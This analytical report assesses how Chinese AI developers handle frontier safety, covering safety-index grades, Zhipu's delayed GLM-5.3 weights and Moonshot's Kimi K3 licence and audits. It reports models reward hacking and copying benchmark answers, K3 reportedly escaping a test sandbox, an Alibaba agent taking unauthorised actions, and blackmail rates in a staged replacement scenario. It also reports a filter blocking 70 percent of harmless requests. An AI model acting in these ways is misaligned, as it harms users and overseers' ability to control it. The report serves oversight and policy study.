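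The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, also finds no published framework at DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba Cloud. The institute had previously listed Zhipu's framework as published in November 2025, but the later finding is probably more reliable. It matches METR's list, and Zhipu answered the institute's survey in the meantime, which gave it a chance to point out a document the researchers had missed. AI Frontiers' report that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments therefore seems right about Zhipu, which by June 2026 was more than a year past the deadline.

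It has become harder for Zhipu to argue that its models are too weak for the commitments to apply. In February 2026, GLM-5 became the first open-weight model to score 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to its technical report, *GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv and colleagues, 2026). CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable overall as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. In August, Zhipu announced that GLM-5.3 had slightly outscored Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding software flaws. After announcing that result, Zhipu can't easily claim that it is far from the frontier, at least in cybersecurity.

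Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee good behaviour. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. But outsiders could compare the old and new texts and criticise the changes, whereas they would not know if DeepSeek had internal rules and loosened them.

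### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, which the institute sorts into six domains. The institute's researchers gather public documents, news reports and outside benchmark results. In April 2026 they also sent each company a 35-question survey. Zhipu answered, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

Seven outside experts then grade the domains they know best. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The experts grade the nine companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), against a fixed standard rather than against each other. Each expert decides how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages the six domains to get the overall score.

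These are the Summer 2026 grades, with Anthropic, the highest-scoring company, for comparison.

| Domain | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
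| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) |

DeepSeek's overall grade fell from D in the previous edition, and Zhipu's fell from D to D-. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed. The difference of 0.01 between Zhipu and Alibaba is meaningless because the grades depend so much on the experts' judgement.

Risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety are the domains that bear most directly on loss of control, and no Chinese company got better than a D- in any of them. The widest gap between DeepSeek and the other two companies, Zhipu and Alibaba, is in current harms, where the grade depends largely on ordinary safety benchmarks. Zhipu's score, almost twice DeepSeek's, therefore doesn't show that people are twice as likely to keep control of its models.

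The risk governance indicator, in the safety frameworks domain, covers who in a company is responsible for a risk, whether anyone independent oversees that person, and how openly the company reports problems. The institute found no clear governance structure at DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba. Zhipu and Alibaba got a little credit for having dedicated safety teams. The companies also got some credit for signing safety commitments, although one reviewer dismissed these as generic.

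The other indicator, internal monitoring and control, measures whether a company can detect and prevent misaligned behaviour when its own staff use a model. China's filing system doesn't cover internal use. The institute credits Zhipu with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and reducing threats from internal use. It gives Alibaba and DeepSeek no similar credit in its summary. Zhipu may have done better partly because it answered the survey, which has three questions on internal use. The institute can't check companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true.

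Zhipu still got an F for existential safety, the domain that includes internal monitoring. Reviewers saw little sign that Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek had engaged with the danger of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The grading is strict, as even Anthropic and OpenAI got only a D+.

The institute's advice to the Chinese companies is less useful than its grades. Its main recommendations to Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek use identical wording, which makes it hard to see what each should do differently. The shared wording also leads the institute to mistakenly treat Alibaba as having no reported incidents when it recommends a whistleblower policy, though elsewhere it cites retaliation against a whistleblower at the company.

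### What companies may tell only the regulator

Chinese companies may do more than the index shows, because they send their safety assessments to the CAC and don't have to publish them. A company that tests its models thoroughly but keeps the results private would get a poor grade. The institute admits that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. To reduce the problem, it gave reviewers an account of Chinese regulation for each domain and let companies describe unpublished work in the survey.

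This objection is strongest for harmful content. A company's filing report has to cover 31 content risks, so Alibaba's and DeepSeek's reports probably describe a lot of testing that the reviewers never saw.

It is much weaker for loss of control, because a complete and honest filing report could leave that risk out. A confidential safety framework wouldn't help much either, because nobody outside the company could hold the company to it.

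Chinese regulation also seems to have helped the companies' grades. The institute writes that the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect the rules they operate under rather than any leadership of their own, which suggests that its reviewers took regulation into account.

A company may have tested for loss of control voluntarily and told only officials, or nobody. Bodies close to the government also test these companies' models. In July 2025, for example, CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and placed two in its high-risk category, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Officials may therefore know things about the models that the companies haven't published.

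The reviewers' more basic complaint is that leaving the most serious risks entirely to government guidance is "complete passivity". Private filings don't address this. Chinese companies wait for the regulator to tell them what to test, but it hasn't told them to test for loss of control.

### Zhipu delays GLM-5.3

Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but, without being ordered to, withheld the weights for about two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. In a Reuters report carried by The Standard, *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. If he is right, neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had done so by then.

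The company's benchmark results help to explain its concern.

| Test, as run by Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming known flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| Developing attacks on real flaws (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours (ExploitGym) | 29 | 105 |

GLM-5.3 was only somewhat better than its predecessor at finding flaws, but far better at turning them into working attacks. Defenders need both skills because they have to know which flaws are dangerous, but attackers can do little with a flaw they can't exploit.

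In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu writes that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The company had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, offers a plausible explanation for the surprise. Zhipu set out to improve the search for flaws, but the training also produced a much larger gain in exploiting them.

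All of this came from further training of the base model that Zhipu had already used for GLM-5.2. A safety rule that applied only to new or larger base models would not have covered the change. In version 1.0, TC260 suggested registering systems above a threshold of computing power and reasoning ability. That might not have covered it either, depending on how the committee measured the two. Tests at intervals during training would have been more likely to detect it.

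### How much the delay achieved

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Axios, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. The DeepLearning.AI article, however, lists the model as available to subscribers and API customers before the weights were released. Both accounts could be true if the restrictions applied mainly to the most sensitive cyber functions, which The Standard says Zhipu reserved for verified users. In that case, Zhipu delayed releasing the weights but did not delay access to the model as a whole.

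That is a sensible order for an open-weight developer, because the company gets some experience with real users before it takes the step it can't reverse.

Zhipu told Reuters that it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The training remains in the model when the weights are published, although other people can undo it. The screening and monitoring are separate systems, so they protect a published model only if whoever runs it chooses to set up something similar. According to Axios, Zhipu acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model after publication.

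A short delay can still give defenders a head start. ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that Zhipu claimed its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, and that it offered to check selected open-source projects for more. Criminals couldn't use the downloaded model to exploit flaws that programmers had repaired before the weights came out. But two weeks is not long for thousands of repairs, many of which would depend on volunteers.

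That also leaves little time for outside testing. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Zhipu released the model. At that pace, a similar assessment of GLM-5.3 would have come too late to affect its release.

There are other reasons not to make too much of the delay. Zhipu announced roughly when it would publish the weights before it had finished its assessments. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, it published them on 25 August, three days before its deadline. The tests may have gone well, but Zhipu hasn't said what result would have made it wait longer. The model card published with the weights includes scores for coding, office work and hacking, but no results from the safety assessment.

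Zhipu did not apply the same caution to the whole model family. Around the same time, it released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, and the DeepLearning.AI article mentions no safety delay for it. The smaller model may well be much less capable of attacks, but the article gives no cyber scores to show whether it is.

Zhipu kept one form of influence over the published weights. The licence is close to the permissive MIT licence, but it requires some very large companies that offer the model as a service to pass a Zhipu security review. Noze puts the threshold at ten billion dollars in revenue. The requirement is well targeted, because large cloud companies can run many copies of the model and can also shut them down. But it doesn't affect a small hosting company or a criminal with enough hardware. It may also serve Zhipu's commercial interests by giving it some say over its biggest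 potential competitors in selling access to the model.

The delay is still the clearest case among the three companies of one giving something up for a safety reason it had stated publicly. Zhipu was losing time against Moonshot's Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model with about the same score on Artificial Analysis' index. But Zhipu was attracting publicity and selling access in the meantime, so it probably gave up little.

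TC260's framework is unlikely to have been the main cause of Zhipu's decision. Version 3.0 came out a month later, and although version 2.0 warned that open weights would help criminals, published accounts of the decision don't mention it. Reuters notes that the company's language echoed Anthropic's scheme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos. American pressure may also have mattered, since Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering how to regulate open models. Zhipu's example suggests that a Chinese company can adopt a safety practice from an American competitor faster than from TC260.

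The stated danger behind Zhipu's delay was also misuse by people, not a model that resists them. A company can reduce misuse by checking who its customers are, but that does nothing about a model that acts on its own. The delay fits what Concordia AI reported in May 2026, that safeguards against misuse were improving across the models it monitors while safety against loss of control stagnated.

### How Zhipu stops its models from cheating

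The model card for GLM-5.3 reports no tests for deception, self-replication or resistance to shutdown. Its footnotes do show that Zhipu expects the model to cheat on ordinary tests. For CyberGym, Zhipu ran the agent in an isolated container, removed the software's change history and limited the agent to a short list of approved websites. In a test of writing whole software projects, Zhipu used fixed rules and an AI judge to prevent unauthorised downloads. For another benchmark, an AI agent checked the solutions for forbidden use of outside services.

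These precautions address models exploiting flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, a behaviour that TC260 describes in version 3.0. They are also stricter than the set-up that let Kimi K3 copy answers from GitHub. The approved sites still included public software libraries, so the agent wasn't completely cut off from the internet.

Zhipu restricted which websites and services the model could use, but its model card doesn't report how often the model tried to use forbidden ones. Zhipu could easily count these attempts and publish the number. A high rate would be a warning even if every attempt failed.

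Zhipu also studied reward hacking and tried to prevent it, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Reward hacking occurs when the model learns to collect the reward without doing the task, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes.

Zhipu needed more practice environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them and, for some tasks, the reward signals too. Another agent graded the results. Zhipu accepted a grader's verdict only if the grader approved a correct solution and rejected an unfinished or untouched one. This check would catch a grader that passes everything, though it might miss one that accepts a clever but wrong solution, the kind a model hacking the reward would find.

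AI systems were helping to train their successor, which is a modest version of the self-accelerating trend that TC260 describes in the preface to version 3.0. Zhipu's staff still designed the process, and nothing suggests that they lost control of it. But as agents do more of this work, people will check a smaller share of what the next model learns from. A safety framework could usefully require the company to disclose that share.

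### Alibaba's agents

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found Alibaba more open than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour, a subject close to loss of control. They also discuss an incident in which an Alibaba system took unauthorised actions as an agent, and credit the company with handling it properly.

Alibaba's handling of the incident is better evidence than a general statement about responsible AI, because it concerns something a system did. The short description doesn't show whether the system resisted its operators or merely exceeded its instructions. Alibaba dealt with the incident, so people could presumably still stop the system. The reviewers still gave the company an F for risk assessment. That grade is compatible with handling the incident well, because a company can do so and still lack a way to discover the same behaviour before release.

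According to the institute, Alibaba's safety work is done by a team responsible for the Qwen models and a company-wide security team. This could work well for agents, whose mistakes may come from the model or from the permissions it is given. But neither team might test whether an agent can be stopped if each expects the other to do it.

The company also makes guard models, separate models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. These are suited to screening for the content risks in China's filing tests, but to catch a misbehaving agent they would also have to monitor how it uses its tools.

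The most visible change to an Alibaba product came from a binding rule. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) reports that in mid-2026, about two weeks before new regulations on human-like AI services took effect, Alibaba took Qwen's agent features offline until it could work out how to comply. The case shows how quickly a large developer will withdraw a feature when a regulation is about to take effect and the company isn't sure its product complies, although Alibaba wasn't responding to loss of control.

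No advisory text has had a comparable effect on Alibaba, even though the company has helped write several and is named in the acknowledgements of TC260's version 2.0. Its experts must know the framework's provisions on human control and emergency stops fairly well, but Alibaba has not yet published a safety framework of its own or any condition under which it would hold back a model.

### DeepSeek's thin record

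DeepSeek got an F in four of the index's six domains and a D- in the other two. The reviewers found little or nothing of substance to assess in its testing for dangerous capabilities, and its results on ordinary safety benchmarks were among the worst. DeepSeek could have filled some of the gaps by answering the survey, but it didn't, even though it had signed a pledge in December 2024 to disclose its safety measures and its models' limits.

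The timing may have counted slightly against DeepSeek. When the institute chose companies for its index in April 2026, DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable, but the institute kept it in because it was still investing in advanced AI. DeepSeek released V4 afterwards. The next edition will be a fairer test of whether the company has become more open as its models have improved.

By August, a version of V4 Pro scored 83.3 percent on CyberGym in Zhipu's tests, 1.2 points behind GLM-5.3. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max scored 78.5 percent. Nobody has independently verified these scores, and Zhipu had an interest in making its own model look good. GLM-5.3 was also well ahead of the other Chinese models at developing attacks, which may be why only Zhipu saw a need to wait. Still, V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 were almost equally able to find security flaws, and only Zhipu is known to have delayed releasing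 its weights for safety. A common threshold would make that decision depend on the model's abilities instead of on which company made it.

DeepSeek has worked on reducing reward hacking by agents, a problem related to loss of control. Concordia AI's newsletter covered its methods in October 2026. DeepSeek has a commercial reason to do this work, because customers don't want a coding agent that alters the tests instead of repairing the program. The same work could make an agent less likely to get round a limit people have set, but only a separate shutdown test would show whether it does.

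## What Moonshot and ByteDance disclose and do

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. It isn't known to have given a safety reason for the delay or named a test result that would have extended it. ByteDance offers its main models as a hosted service, so it can change or withdraw them, as it did with some agents in mid-2026. Neither company was on METR's list of published frontier safety policies in December 2025, and the AI Safety Index grades neither, so outsiders have less information about them than about Zhipu or Alibaba.

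| | Moonshot | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| Published frontier safety framework | None by December 2025 | None by December 2025 |
| Reported tests for deception, autonomy or self-replication | None in K3's model card; the technical report covers hacking | Known results come from Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Stated condition for stopping or delaying a release | None in K3's model card or licence | None in the pledges it has backed |
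| Release staged, limited or changed for safety | Weights followed the service by 11 days, with no known safety reason | Agents withdrawn as a regulation approached |
| Link to TC260's framework | None in K3's model card or licence | Its cloud business helped draft a related guide |

Either company may run tests that it doesn't publish.

### What Moonshot published with K3

According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot said on launch day that it would release the weights by 27 July and give more detail on training and evaluation in a later technical report. The first customers therefore used the model before they could read that report.

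Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives dozens of scores for reasoning, coding, office work and vision, but has no section on safety tests. It advertises K3's ability to work through long engineering sessions "with minimal human oversight". The closest it comes to safety is a footnote on Moonshot's own coding benchmark, which includes some cybersecurity and safety-related tasks. The footnote gives no figure for K3 but reports how often rival models refused a task or passed it to a fallback. Claude Fable 5 did so on 14 of the 80 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol on ten and GPT-5.5 on three.

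Some of the scores would belong in a frontier safety framework. PostTrainBench, for example, tests how well an agent can train another language model. K3 scored 36.6, compared with 41.4 for Claude Fable 5 and 34.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Kimi K3*, a summary of the technical report by the newsletter arxiviq, K3 also rewrote the code for one component of its own architecture and cut that component's running time from 283.6 to 114.4 milliseconds. This is a small example of the self-accelerating trend that TC260 describes in version 3.0. Moonshot presents such results as achievements, whereas a safety framework would also set the score that should lead to stronger safeguards.

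The technical report does cover one dangerous capability, finding and exploiting software flaws. According to arxiviq, K3 found 16 previously unknown flaws in open-source systems, but failed to produce a working attack in 75 percent of the cases that required it to gain higher privileges in an operating system's kernel. It sometimes submitted an attack without checking that it worked, or got stuck debugging. Results like these count as published safety results under the rule SemiAnalysis used in its survey of Chinese releases, though they weren't available on launch day.

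The summary mentions no test for deception, self-copying or resistance to shutdown, but it is mostly about K3's architecture and could easily have left one out. It reports that Moonshot trained its agents inside small virtual machines, which separate each agent from the computer it runs on. This is a sensible precaution, but an agent can still reach outside systems if someone leaves the network open.

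Moonshot discloses even less about training data. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* page notes that the model card does not identify the pretraining datasets or explain how the company collected and labelled them, so outsiders can't use the card to check whether Moonshot followed TC260's advice to leave out sensitive weapons data.

### Eleven days between the service and the weights

Outside testers were able to examine K3 during the gap before Moonshot released the weights, which it could not undo. The British and American institutes published their assessment on 23 July, four days before the release. NIST reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. Moonshot could still have postponed the release, but it kept to its date.

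The scores make that decision look less careless. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack, K3 scored 32 percent. It never reached the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the most capable models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. GLM-5.3, whose weights Zhipu held back in August, scored 54.4 percent in Zhipu's own test. The two tests seem comparable, because the older GLM-5.2 scored about 24 percent on both. A threshold of, say, 40 percent would have allowed the release of K3 but not GLM-5.3, so both companies could have been applying the same standard. Moonshot has not published its standard, so outsiders can't tell whether they were.

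Later test results were somewhat more worrying. The security firm Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3 and reported in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that it was particularly effective at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. The model adapted public attack techniques, built its own tools and checked each stage before starting the next.

Moonshot also had commercial and political reasons to publish K3's weights quickly. Three days after the launch, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. That limited access to K3, though not for safety reasons. Publishing the weights would let other companies serve some of the demand. The day after the launch, The Wire China reports, Xi urged the World AI Conference to seize a historic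 opportunity to encourage open source, though he warned about AI in the same speech.

Frontier Security reported in August that K3 had escaped its test sandbox. Moonshot did not immediately comment to Reuters or to Bloomberg, whose report The Straits Times published as *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. News searches turned up no later statement. Moonshot may have replied to Frontier privately, but users of the published model would have benefited from knowing whether the company had reproduced the behaviour and whether it planned to correct it. In the American cases that summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reported breaches involving their own models.

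### A licence that protects revenue

The K3 licence, in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository, lets anyone run, modify and sell the model, with three main conditions. Users must obey the law. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3". A company that sells access to language models and, together with its affiliates, earns more than 20 million dollars in a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.

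The agreement is new. According to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the previous year's K2 licence added only the naming rule to the standard MIT licence. Moonshot has therefore become stricter about who can profit from its models, but not about how people use them. TC260 advises open-source developers to disclose risks and define prohibited uses, but the K3 licence prohibits no particular use beyond what the law already forbids. It also has no clause for withdrawing a faulty version.

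The separate agreement could still become a useful safety measure. Moonshot could use it to require hosting companies to monitor agents, install corrected versions and stop the model on request. Its revenue threshold is 20 million dollars, compared with the ten billion dollars above which Zhipu requires a security review for GLM-5.3, so it covers many more hosting companies. But the licence doesn't mention such safety terms, and the agreements may deal only with money. The licence also exempts internal use, so a company of any size can give K3 to its own engineers as an agent without an agreement.

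### The same model with and without Moonshot's filter

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), published on 10 August, suggests how much can change when a model leaves its developer's service. Agarwal tested K3 on Moonshot's service with its filter on, and then the official weights on another company's servers without a filter.

| Result | Moonshot's service | Weights on another host |
|---|---|---|
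| Chose blackmail in a staged scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score under pressure (out of 1) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Refused harmful requests | 98% | 86.5% |
| Refused harmless requests | 70% | 4% |
| Tried to persuade users in the "undermining control" category | 7% | 95% |

The blackmail test comes closest to loss of control in the strong sense, because the usual scenario gives a model that is about to be replaced a way to pressure the person responsible. K3 was far from the worst model in this test. DeepSeek V4 Pro used blackmail in 98 percent of runs, GPT-4o in 13 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. On the unfiltered host, K3 did not leak information or let someone die in two other scenarios that gave it the chance.

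The filter may not explain the whole difference between the columns, because Agarwal also switched K3's reasoning off in the second set-up. A third run, with reasoning on and no filter, would help to separate the two effects. The refusal figures are clearer, because Moonshot's service returned empty answers to most of the harmless questions. A filter that blocks 70 percent of harmless requests in a test is a crude safeguard, and a company hosting K3 for paying customers would be tempted to leave it out.

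Agarwal also read 100 transcripts of the blackmail test himself and found that K3 had identified the scenario as a test in every one. In 53 it named Anthropic, which had published the original experiment. TC260 warns of this problem in version 3.0. The 4 percent figure may therefore be a poor guide to how K3 behaves when it thinks the situation is real. On the unfiltered host, K3 noticed the test in 91 percent of runs and still chose blackmail in about a quarter.

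This is one person's self-published work, and each scenario was a single exchange in which the model had no tools. The appendix also labels the blackmail figures differently from the main text. Moonshot had not replied by publication, four days after Agarwal asked it to. But the logs are public, so others can check his results, unlike those of a company's private tests.

### What is known about ByteDance

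Most of the evidence on ByteDance comes from documents it signed or helped write, and from outside tests. Its cloud business, Volcano Engine, helped draft TC260's January 2026 guide to using AI applications and the seven national standards on connecting agents. Douyin, its Chinese video service, helped initiate the November 2026 pact on agents. These texts mostly concern ordinary security and how agents connect. But the pact includes a circuit breaker, so ByteDance has publicly backed at least one of the measures TC260 recommended in 2025.

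Only one of these texts, the December 2024 pledge, mentions frontier risks. In it, Volcano Engine promised to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, but the promise may not cover the people who train ByteDance's Seed models.

In Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, a safety reminder barely reduced Doubao Seed 1.8's use of malicious code. ByteDance could have its service scan any software an agent tries to install, independently of the model. That would fit TC260's advice to check outside tools for vulnerabilities, and customers wouldn't have to do anything. The laboratory's results don't show whether ByteDance had found the weakness itself or what it has done since.

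ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant raises the same questions for consumers. An agent that can operate a phone may be able to read private messages or make payments, which puts privacy and account security at risk. The industry ministry's test requirement for devices with built-in agents would presumably apply to phones sold with the assistant. Several parties can stop a phone assistant, which is an advantage over a coding agent on a server. The phone maker can remove its permissions, other companies can block it from their apps, and ByteDance can cut it off if the model runs on its servers. These controls should be enough for an assistant that makes mistakes, but if it had learned to hide what it was doing, the companies might see no reason to use them.

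ByteDance has shown that it can withdraw an agent quickly. Trivium China reported that it followed Alibaba in taking AI agents offline as new rules on human-like AI services approached in mid-2026. Both companies were responding to a regulation, not to a test for loss of control.

### Which measures each company could apply

ByteDance could apply most of TC260's measures to Doubao at any time, while Moonshot would have to apply many of them before publishing a model or persuade other companies to apply them.

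| Measure | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Leave weapons data out of training | Developer, before training | Developer, before training |
| Filter requests and answers | Developer, at any time | Whoever hosts the copy |
| Return to an earlier version | Developer, for all users | Each host separately |
| Require approval for risky actions | Developer, in its own products | Whoever builds the agent |
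| Circuit breaker | Developer, across its service | Each host, for its own copies |
| Independent testing | Testers depend on access to the service | Anyone with enough hardware |

In Agarwal's audit, Moonshot's filter blocked 93 percent of a set of multiple-choice biology questions that researchers use as a rough measure of weapons-related knowledge. On the unfiltered host, K3 answered 88.9 percent of the same questions correctly, slightly more than GPT-4o. Moonshot therefore seems to rely mainly on the filter, although ordinary biology training would also help a model answer many of the questions. If the company had kept the most sensitive material out of training, the model would have had some protection even when others ran the weights without the filter.

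TC260's measures don't address one weakness of hosted models. The company can loosen a filter overnight, just as it can tighten one, or replace the model behind the same product name, and customers may not notice. A test of Doubao in March may therefore be of little use in June. Published weights don't change, so a test result for the July version of K3 remains valid for every unmodified copy.

Publishing a model also makes it easier for outsiders to find faults in it. The British and American institutes ran only some of their cyber tests on K3 because of how it was hosted at the time, whereas Irregular could later run all three of its test suites on its own copy. Under China's standards, outside bodies and security researchers would test and audit open models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Moonshot's approach suits that plan better than ByteDance's, but if an auditor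 reports a serious fault in Doubao, ByteDance can correct it for everyone.

K3's size gives Moonshot a little more control than the table suggests. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes and need expensive servers, so relatively few organisations can run them, and many of those that sell access will need a contract with Moonshot. An agent would also find it harder to copy a model that large to another machine unnoticed. This protection may not last, since developers can use a large model to train smaller ones.

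Moonshot also runs its own service, where it could install a circuit breaker as easily as ByteDance could. ByteDance has also published the weights of Seed-OSS-36B, which is nearly 80 times smaller than K3 and can run on far cheaper equipment. The smaller model may be much less capable of causing harm, but copies could spread to many more machines. A safety reminder did nothing to stop it from using malicious code in Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, and ByteDance can't add a scanner to the copies that other people run.
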